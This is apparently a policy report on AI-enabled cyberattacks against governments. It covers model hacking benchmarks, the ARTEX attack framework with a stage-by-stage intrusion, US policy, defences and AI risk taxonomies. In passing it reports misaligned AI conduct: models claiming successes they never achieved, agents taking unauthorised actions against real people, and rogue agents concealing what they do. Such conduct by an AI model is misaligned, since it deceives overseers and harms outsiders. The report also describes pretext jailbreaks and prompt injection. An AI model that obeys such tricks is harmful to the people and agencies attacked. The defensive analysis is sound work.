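In these ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could have obtained a password or got past the firewall. It also has explicit instructions. Most importantly, the ranges have no active defenders. In a well-run agency, a security analyst might notice strange logins partway through the attack and disconnect the machine.

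### Booz Allen's comparison of 18 models

Booz Allen's test includes the break-in itself. Each model controlled an attacking computer and had to take over a network built on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. The model started with a stolen employee login in some attempts and with nothing in others. It passed through up to seven stages, ending with control of every account. Booz Allen used network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors to check what each model had done, which matters because models sometimes report successes they haven't had.

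The overall score is the average of a score for finding flaws and a score for progress through the intrusion:

overall = (finding flaws + intrusion) / 2

The table gives eight of the 18 models, with the furthest stage each reached.

| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Overall | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (US) | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 (US) | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
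| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (US) | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 13 | 34 | 23 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (US) | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Mythos took full control in every attempt that began with a stolen login. It was also the only model to take full control from outside the network without a stolen login. About two thirds of the models reliably got into the network from outside, even if they then got stuck.

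Models with the same average score can differ in ways that matter to an agency. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 both scored 38, but Muse Spark was better at taking over a network and Kimi K3 at finding flaws. Booz Allen also concluded that American and Chinese models did not differ substantially, which is hard to reconcile with its own results. The nine American models averaged 38 and the nine Chinese models 19, although some of the Chinese models were small.

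Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but it describes sensors and logs rather than a security team trying to remove the attacker. In separate tests, it fed false information to the attacking models, which cut their success by more than 95%. The firm has a commercial interest in that result because Booz Allen (2026) launched a product for defending against AI attackers on the day it released the report. It also sells to the US government, so its call for urgent spending deserves some caution. The rankings are more credible because the firm doesn't sell the models.

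The ranking in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) has already changed. It now covers 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first and GPT-6.1 Sol fourth. Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, whether or not it had a stolen login.

### How attempts, budget and software change a score

A model that usually fails can still succeed if an attacker runs it several times. If it finishes "The Last Ones" in three attempts out of ten, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or crash the machine the attacker was using, which would make later attempts harder.

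Spending more on each attempt also helps. Testers limit how many tokens a model can process, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published, compared results at different limits for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that progress rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

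steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for each model, so every tenfold increase in tokens adds about b steps. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each further gain costs more, since the next b steps would take a billion tokens. But raising the limit takes money rather than skill, and foreign intelligence services are well funded.

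Comparisons between old and new models are less reliable at high token budgets. For the first test of Mythos Preview, AISI had ten runs at up to 100 million tokens for each of the newest models, five for most of the older ones and none for the oldest two.

The software around the model can matter even more. In Booz Allen's main test, each model typed commands one at a time without any help. The firm then gave Claude Sonnet a harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. With the harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos, after coming 15th in the main test, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with an optimised harness, so their scores may also be far below what an attacker could get from them.

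A model can also score low because it refuses a task. OpenAI's general model declined a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version tuned for cybersecurity did it. AISI therefore switches off some safety filters and gives agents open internet access in its tests, according to its *Incident Report*. This is the right way to measure capability, because a determined attacker may get around the filters or use a model without any. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the product to do.

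All these tests measure a model working alone, but many attackers will be people using one for help. AISI commissioned a randomised trial to measure that help, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Comparing the two groups isolates what AI adds for people of different skill levels, but the trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

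### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It limited the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

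An agency benefits from Glasswing when one of these companies fixes a product the agency uses and the agency installs the fix. Glasswing doesn't help in this way with software that only one agency uses, such as a benefits system a contractor wrote for it in the 1980s. Some agencies have had direct access to Mythos. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is experimenting with it to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). These two uses show why the model is hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

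The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review for US policymakers, concluded that limiting access to frontier models may delay the spread of their attack abilities but can't stop it, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of these, GLM-5.2, has already taken full control of Booz Allen's network at least once.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

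Mythos also changed US policy. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. After consulting CISA's director and other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

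The same departments had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government cannot use that section of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

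The order also deals with the flaws that such models find. Within 30 days, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Without coordination, ten companies with similar models could each report the same flaw to a supplier while a worse one waits to be fixed. CISA also had to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals and small utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help the organisations that Glasswing leaves out.

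The Commerce Department's testing centre was already doing some of this work. In May it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and it had completed over 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The centre still published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction doesn't seem to cover every Chinese model.

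### What the government has built since August

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is unclassified. The White House still had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

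In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He didn't say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model under the framework. The White House had told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. This is a serious gap, because testing before release is most valuable for those models. A company can withdraw a hosted model after a bad test result, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

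Critics dispute that the system is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks before the limited release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

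The think tank, which consistently opposes the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But its main complaint is hard to answer while the rules are secret, because a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether officials applied it fairly.

Supporters of classified testing may still worry that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would take extra time, although these centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies. Some secrecy is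 sensible because developers could train models to do well or badly on a published test, but it prevents counties and civilian agencies from using the results to plan their own defences.

### Sudden jump or long trend?

In June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier AI would change cybersecurity within months. Meserole, whose organisation represents Anthropic, OpenAI and four other large developers, told Congress the same month that the latest models "should not have come as a surprise".

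Meserole first cites scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software bugs. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models reached around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole also lists flaws that AI found in real software: one in a widely used database in summer 2024, 15 in several projects in spring 2025, and about 20 more found by Google's Big Sleep agent in summer 2025.

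This evidence is weaker than it looks. SWE-bench measures programming rather than hacking, and because its scores can't exceed 100%, it has little room to show a large improvement. The counts of flaws come from different teams with different budgets, so they can't establish a rate of progress. Epoch AI, which combines several cybersecurity tests into one index, found that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than earlier models.

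AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI couldn't say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

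Ability that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. These estimates depend on a cap on the number of tokens a model can use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that without the cap, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon reliably. AISI warned against treating any single test as a precise measure.

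The two positions are fairly close, because even a steady trend can bring major change within months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, ability grows about 2.4 times in half a year. Meserole used the trend to argue that officials should have prepared earlier, which is also a reason to hurry now. The disagreement matters more for forecasting, because defenders would have time to catch up after a one-off jump but not if the trend had become faster.

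Like GAO, the National Academies' experts found no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI attacks or defends computer systems. They also found no accepted way to track how this changes. AISI and Booz Allen use different networks, starting points and scoring methods, so nobody can convert a success rate from one into a score on the other's index. The experts still expected attackers to benefit first, because AI can speed up finding and exploiting flaws more easily than coordinating repairs across an organisation. They thought defenders could gain the advantage in the longer term, because defenders can see inside their own systems.

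### What a score means for one agency

The chance that an attacker takes over a particular agency's network depends on several things that a model's score doesn't include:

P(takeover) = P(attack) × P(entry) × P(completion)

Here P(entry) is the chance that an attack gets into the network, and P(completion) is the chance that an intruder finishes the attack before anyone stops it. AISI's ranges measure something close to P(completion) on a network that nobody is defending. They don't measure how many attackers are interested in the agency or whether its staff reuse passwords.

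Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is monitoring, and the agency has a 5% chance of catching it at each step. The chance of going undetected through all 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%, which reduces the model's overall chance of success from 60% to about 12%. Real detection is less regular, but the example shows how much even mediocre monitoring could lower an attack's chance of success.

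A town council with one technician and no monitoring is much closer to the conditions in AISI's range, so it has more reason to take the 60% figure seriously. Meserole expects small organisations in water, health care and local government to suffer most, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

A high score means no agency can rely on attacks being slow or requiring rare skills. If models can move from one stolen login to full control, one stolen login shouldn't give access to everything. An agency can act on this without knowing which model currently scores highest. A low score is much less informative, because a better harness, a larger budget or a new version of the model could raise it.

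An agency can learn more by testing its own systems. AISI described a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a cloud system to reach other users' work and data. The attack combined five steps, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used less than £150 of tokens to find it, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Staff time would add to the cost, but most agencies could afford it. Agencies should keep the model off the open internet while it works, because agents in another AISI test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

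## How attackers use AI agents against governments

Criminals and foreign states now use AI agents to attack organisations, including government bodies. Many use what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that automates stages of a cyberattack with AI agents.

The best-known AI agent system that attackers use is ARTEX, which a developer called "Autumn-27" released on GitHub in July 2026. The developer said it was for authorised penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and describes a goal in ordinary language. Specialised agents then turn the goal into commands, run them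 and use the results to choose the next ones. An office agent that drafts reports works in much the same way, but uses file search and email instead of hacking tools.

DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common models on the servers that attackers controlled. They are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI notes that they have no visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. An American company can therefore do little to stop these attackers by restricting its own best model.

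### An intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal personal records from US states. One state has a well-protected benefits website but also an old portal where suppliers submit invoices.

The criminals choose the states and tell the framework what they want. Agents then list each state's internet-facing systems and scan them for weaknesses. The FBI says that ARTEX excels at finding systems that get little security attention, such as supplier portals and old services. A human attacker might not bother with an invoice portal, but an agent can check one in every state with little extra effort.

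To get in, agents try many known weaknesses in quick succession, including SQL injection, weak administrator passwords and logins leaked in earlier breaches. When a request fails, they change it and try again. They also look for secrets that people have left in public. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to identify themselves. An agent with such a secret could act as that application inside the organisation. In the example, the invoice portal has a weak administrator password, so the agent logs in.

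The agent next looks for ways to gain more privileges. The FBI reports that agents tested what stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do, at less than a second per check. They also forged an administrator's token using keys that the victim had not replaced. Testing credentials used to be slow because an attacker had to try each one and read the result.

Agents also map the network so they can move through it. They listed more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory and looked for Windows machines without a particular security product. They then tried to reach the servers that control all the accounts, but security software on the machines blocked the attempts.

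Finally, agents can copy the data out. Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. People still have to decide whether to sell such data, demand money for it or pass it to an intelligence service.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026) says these attacks aren't yet fully autonomous, because people choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. The FBI says ARTEX needs little human involvement after someone sets the objective. Both can be true if overseeing an attack takes little effort. One person could then watch several intrusions at once and step in only when an agent gets stuck.

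### From single campaigns to a wave

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The attackers told Claude it was doing authorised security tests. Some of the logins Claude reported didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic based the attribution on its own investigation and did not name the victims.

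A few months later the security company Gambit Security reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude, with some help from ChatGPT, to steal data from Mexican government bodies. In both cases the attackers used commercial services, whose suppliers could look for misuse and close accounts. A supplier can't do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private server.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) brought the autumn 2026 wave to public attention in October. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-0940 had used ARTEX in an attack involving ConnectWise, a software supplier. Canada's cyber centre describes the group as a Chinese actor and says it used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

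The FBI wrote on 13 November that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are separate customer areas in a cloud service. This figure is better read as the number of organisations that the agents tried to enter than as the number they breached. The version of the warning in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers only to attempted sign-ins, as does Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

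Other state groups soon adopted the tool. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft classifies as a Chinese state group, and Onyx Sleet, which it classifies as a North Korean one. Microsoft says the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords.

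The developer of the AI hacking tool ARTEX withdrew it on 8 October, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The centre also looked at servers around the world that run AI hacking tools, and linked about 46% of them to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. These percentages don't measure each tool's share of attacks, and some of the servers may belong to legitimate testers.

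Britain's NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). As recently as late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

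*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that by the end of November, firms that help victims of cyberattacks were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier. That fits the NCSC's account, but the figures cover all breaches, whether or not attackers used AI.

### Which government breaches officials have tied to AI

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, is the clearest official statement that attackers have used these tools against US government bodies. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving them at civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It named no victims, and a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

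The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government and law enforcement, among other sectors, since at least October. The FBI didn't identify the victims or the culprits either, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

Many US government bodies disclosed breaches during the same weeks. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the federal courts and the FBI, but does not tie any of these breaches to AI. Some of the civilian departments may be among CISA's unnamed cases. CISA's statement is about civilian executive agencies, so it can't cover the Defense Department, the CIA or the courts.

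| Organisation attacked | Public link to AI | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US civilian agencies, states and localities | Numerous incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks | CISA |
| Unnamed government and law enforcement bodies | AI-enabled campaigns since at least October | FBI |
| European Commission | Attackers reportedly used ARTEX | Martin |
| Canadian government networks | Attackers appear to have used AI-enabled tools | The Canadian government |
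| The US departments, intelligence bodies and courts in Greig's list | No link to any particular breach | None |

The Canadian government found unauthorised activity on its networks and said that the hackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) then reported a breach that affected about 125,000 documents. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, distinguishes a confirmed breach of NEXCOL, the export controls system, from the suspected AI activity. The timing alone does not show that AI agents stole the documents.

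The same caution applies to the widespread US technology outages in November. They affected Microsoft services, the National Security Agency and the Department of Agriculture, and some people suspected cyberattacks. Skinner noted that officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, though Agriculture reported a cyber incident.

Linking a breach to AI is difficult because an agent uses the same techniques as a person. The FBI advises investigators to look for very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the immediate use of newly found credentials. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex" in the text that a program sends to identify itself to a website. An attacker can change that text, so AI may have been involved in some breaches that have no known link to it.

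An attacker who uses ARTEX also isn't necessarily Chinese, since anyone can download it. Canada's cyber centre knows of servers running ARTEX that have targeted Canadian organisations for months, but it hasn't attributed the activity to anyone. It adds that a targeted organisation hasn't necessarily been breached.

### Whether the tools bring anything new

CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. According to Martin, the NCSC similarly said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

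Amazon has reported a possible exception. Chinese hackers allegedly used a framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's supplier, while breaking into several Asian universities, Greig reported. The technique wouldn't be new, since people have always searched for unknown flaws. But if an agent found the flaw, CISA's claim about vulnerabilities would be too strong. The attackers would have been able to exploit a flaw that they might never have found themselves, and no patch would have existed.

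One possible zero-day doesn't show that this happens often. In Booz Allen's tests, only Anthropic's most advanced models identified an unreported flaw in a large library, and the DeepSeek models most common on ARTEX servers are much cheaper. CISA's claim is therefore probably true of most current attacks, but it may stop being true as cheap models improve.

If the NCSC's "typical" attacker is already competent, its statement that the tools provide no new capability is consistent with the FBI's warning that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks. ARTEX mostly saves time for a skilled Chinese group, but it gives a novice abilities that used to take years to learn.

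Agents can also do a lot of harm with existing techniques, simply by letting attackers attempt more intrusions. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. A group that attacks 20 agencies by hand would probably breach none, but one that uses agents to attack 2,000 could expect about 20 breaches.

### Three hours and the patching deadline

In its fastest attacks, Storm-0940 took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems. Greig says Canadian officials dealt with these attacks, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security presents them as part of Storm-0940's wider campaign. The three-hour figure probably comes from Microsoft's investigation.

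CISA's alert refers agencies to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets out how to prioritise security updates by risk. A 2021 CISA directive generally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting. That is 112 times as long as three hours, and even a one-day deadline would be eight times as long.

But the three hours start when an attacker chooses a target, while a patching deadline starts when officials or the supplier announce the flaw. An agency that has already installed the fix is safe from that flaw however fast the attack is, but one that is still waiting could be breached even if it meets its deadline.

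The chance of a breach depends heavily on how often attackers come looking. If they check an agency for a particular flaw at random times, once every m days on average, the chance that they check at least once in the t days before it installs the patch is:

1 − e^(−t/m)

In a hypothetical example, attackers working by hand check an agency's systems for a flaw every 70 days on average. If the agency takes 14 days to patch the flaw, there is an 18% chance that attackers will check before it finishes. If they use AI agents to check every 7 days on average, the chance rises to 86%. Patching within one day would cut it to 13%. The example shows why a patching deadline that was once reasonable can become dangerous, and why faster patching still helps against attacks that take only hours.

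The NCSC has urged organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few agencies could patch every system that quickly, because they have to test updates to old software first. They may also have many more updates to install. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession. Ranking updates by risk is therefore sensible for agencies that can't install them all at once, even if no patching deadline is short enough to beat the fastest attacks.

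Some of the routes the FBI lists have no patch. An update won't fix a weak password, a key in public code or a supplier's account with too much access, and a zero-day has no update until the software's supplier learns of it.

### Defences that work without a patch

The state with the invoice portal could have stopped the attack in several places, for example by taking the portal off the public internet and letting only registered suppliers connect. CISA's first recommendation is to limit internet-facing systems. This works against unknown flaws as well as known ones, because an agent has to reach a system to attack it. The state can't do the same with its benefits website, because the public needs to use it.

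Phishing-resistant login, such as with a physical security key, would make the stolen administrator password useless. It doesn't protect applications, which log in without a person. The FBI recommends replacing applications' permanent credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only a particular task.

If the agent got in anyway, network barriers could confine it to the invoice system, and least privilege would stop the portal's account from opening the benefits database. Security software on individual machines can also help at this stage. The FBI found that it blocked attempts to reach the servers that control accounts. The agents had also looked for machines without such software, so an agency should install it everywhere it can.

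Agents often combine several minor weaknesses. For instance, a government portal might have a weak password, an old key in a configuration file and an account with slightly too much access. A team working down a list sorted by severity might leave all three until last. The FBI advises organisations to first fix weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data.

Monitoring still helps because current attack frameworks generate activity that is easy to detect. Hundreds of requests in a few minutes should trigger an alert, but a person or an automated system has to respond in time. If an attack starts at 1 a.m. and takes three hours, an analyst who reads the alert at 8 a.m. sees it four hours after the attack ended. The FBI therefore wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review what happened.

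Automatic isolation needs limits, because a false alarm could cut off a benefits system on payment day. CISA recommends that organisations approve and test containment actions in advance, and name the people who may take them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends practising for incidents that unfold in hours rather than days, and keeping tested backups offline. Backups help an agency restore its services, but they don't protect data that has already been stolen.

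According to Martin, the NCSC says basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. But the NCSC is more likely to see noisy attacks than quiet ones, and both the British and Canadian centres warn that future tools may be harder to detect. Agencies should therefore rely more on limiting access, which works even against quiet attackers, than on recognising the signs of today's frameworks.

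### Why defenders can't use agents as freely

Defenders already use AI effectively. British teams used it to find hundreds of weaknesses in government code, and Hugging Face used it to review thousands of events after a break-in to its own systems. In both cases, people decided what to do with the results.

The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on, Martin reported. If a tax agency's agent crashes a server, people may be unable to file their returns, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes one loses little and can try another target. Even so, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can do much to realise the potential of autonomous defensive agents.

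In July the NCSC described a plan for future "red" agents that look for an organisation's weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches in real time, according to Futurescot. Red agents seem closer to practical use than blue ones, since an agency can run them on a copy of a system. The FBI already recommends automated testing, because an annual test by people may miss routes that attackers' agents would find.

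A defensive agent also has to read material that an attacker controls. The FBI has seen attack traffic labeled with reassuring terms such as "authorized" and "security-scan". An agent reading the logs might treat that traffic as legitimate, or follow a prompt injection hidden in the same place. Simple rules would be safer for urgent decisions. For example, software can block any account that makes 500 failed requests in a minute without using a language model, so the wording of the traffic can't affect the block.

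Small public bodies may not be able to run either kind of system. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos says that the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The FBI's new Countershift programme advises organisations to prepare for such decisions, but small operators would still need staff at night to make them. Thomas wants the federal government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Security companies would profit from that spending, but small utilities do need the monitoring, because attackers' agents can work through the night when nobody is watching.

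## The categories used to sort AI security risks

A list of risk categories prompts assessors to ask about every kind of failure, including kinds they have never dealt with. A network specialist checking a new agent without such a list will probably look at passwords and firewalls, and a data scientist at how often the model is wrong. Both may fail to ask whether a stranger's email could take control of the agent. Without a shared vocabulary, people often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise, according to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a review of one such list by the consultancy Thoughtworks.

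The main schemes differ in whether they sort risks by where they come from, what part AI plays, which weakness makes them possible, what an attacker does, or how much an agent can do.

### The five categories of the Five Eyes agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners divide the risks of AI agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. For example, an email assistant might be able to write to any inbox in the organisation.
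- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices when setting an agent up. An out-of-date list of permitted commands might let it run one that it should no longer use.
- Behaviour risks are harmful actions that the agent's owner didn't intend. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates, because installing them means restarting.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems. A small fault might make agents keep handing each other a vague task until the system runs out of computing power.
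- Accountability risks make it hard to find out what caused an action. After a wrong payment, investigators might find parts of the decision in three agents' logs and no explanation in any of them.

The categories overlap, even in the agencies' own examples. The agencies class the patching agent that deletes firewall logs for an insider as a behaviour risk, but it is also a confused deputy, which they discuss under privilege. They also put made-up answers under accountability, where few assessors would look for them.

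This does little harm if an assessor asks about all five categories. It matters more if an agency counts its incidents by category, because two careful people could file the same incident under different categories.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Many organisations use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to plan their security. It lists outcomes to achieve, such as knowing what equipment the organisation has, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, applies those outcomes to AI. Its three focus areas are protecting AI systems ("secure"), using AI for defence ("defend") and resisting attacks that use AI ("thwart").

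One outcome, for example, is knowing what equipment the organisation has. To secure its AI, an agency would add its models and agents to the inventory. To defend with AI, it might use a model to search the network for unlisted machines. To resist AI-enabled attacks, it would look first for forgotten portals, such as one for invoices, on the assumption that attackers' agents will find them quickly.

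The areas overlap on purpose. For example, an agent that reads security logs is a defence and also an AI system that needs protecting, and it may face an attacker's agents.

The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The consultancy Tevora expected a fuller public draft in the summer, after working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Agencies can use the profile's questions, but they can't yet treat it as a finished standard.

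NIST is also updating a more technical taxonomy, which classifies attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that adds an index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

### OWASP's lists of vulnerabilities

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking the worst flaws in web applications, published a list of security risks for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP developed the list with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025), and it is still the current edition. The descriptions and examples below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

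| Category | What goes wrong | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new aim | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent does damage with a legitimate tool | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its role | None |
| Supply chain | An attacker tampers with a component the agent loads | An attack through a tool that connects agents to GitHub |
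| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | A flaw in the agent AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information changes what the agent does later | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
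| Exploiting human trust | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own account or conceals what it does | A coding agent from Replit |

The Amazon Q entry presumably refers to the July 2025 attack on an official release, which would fit the supply chain category at least as well as tool misuse.

OWASP also has a list for language-model applications in general, which it updated in August 2026 after comparing experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third time running, but wouldn't make the top ten on the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection.

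That may be right, but it would be hard to disprove. Incident records may also list the result, such as a data leak, and leave out the injection that caused it. Experts' opinions and the incident data agreed much more closely on leaks of sensitive information, which came second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model too many functions, too much access or too much freedom, rose from sixth place to third.

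### MITRE ATLAS and attackers' techniques

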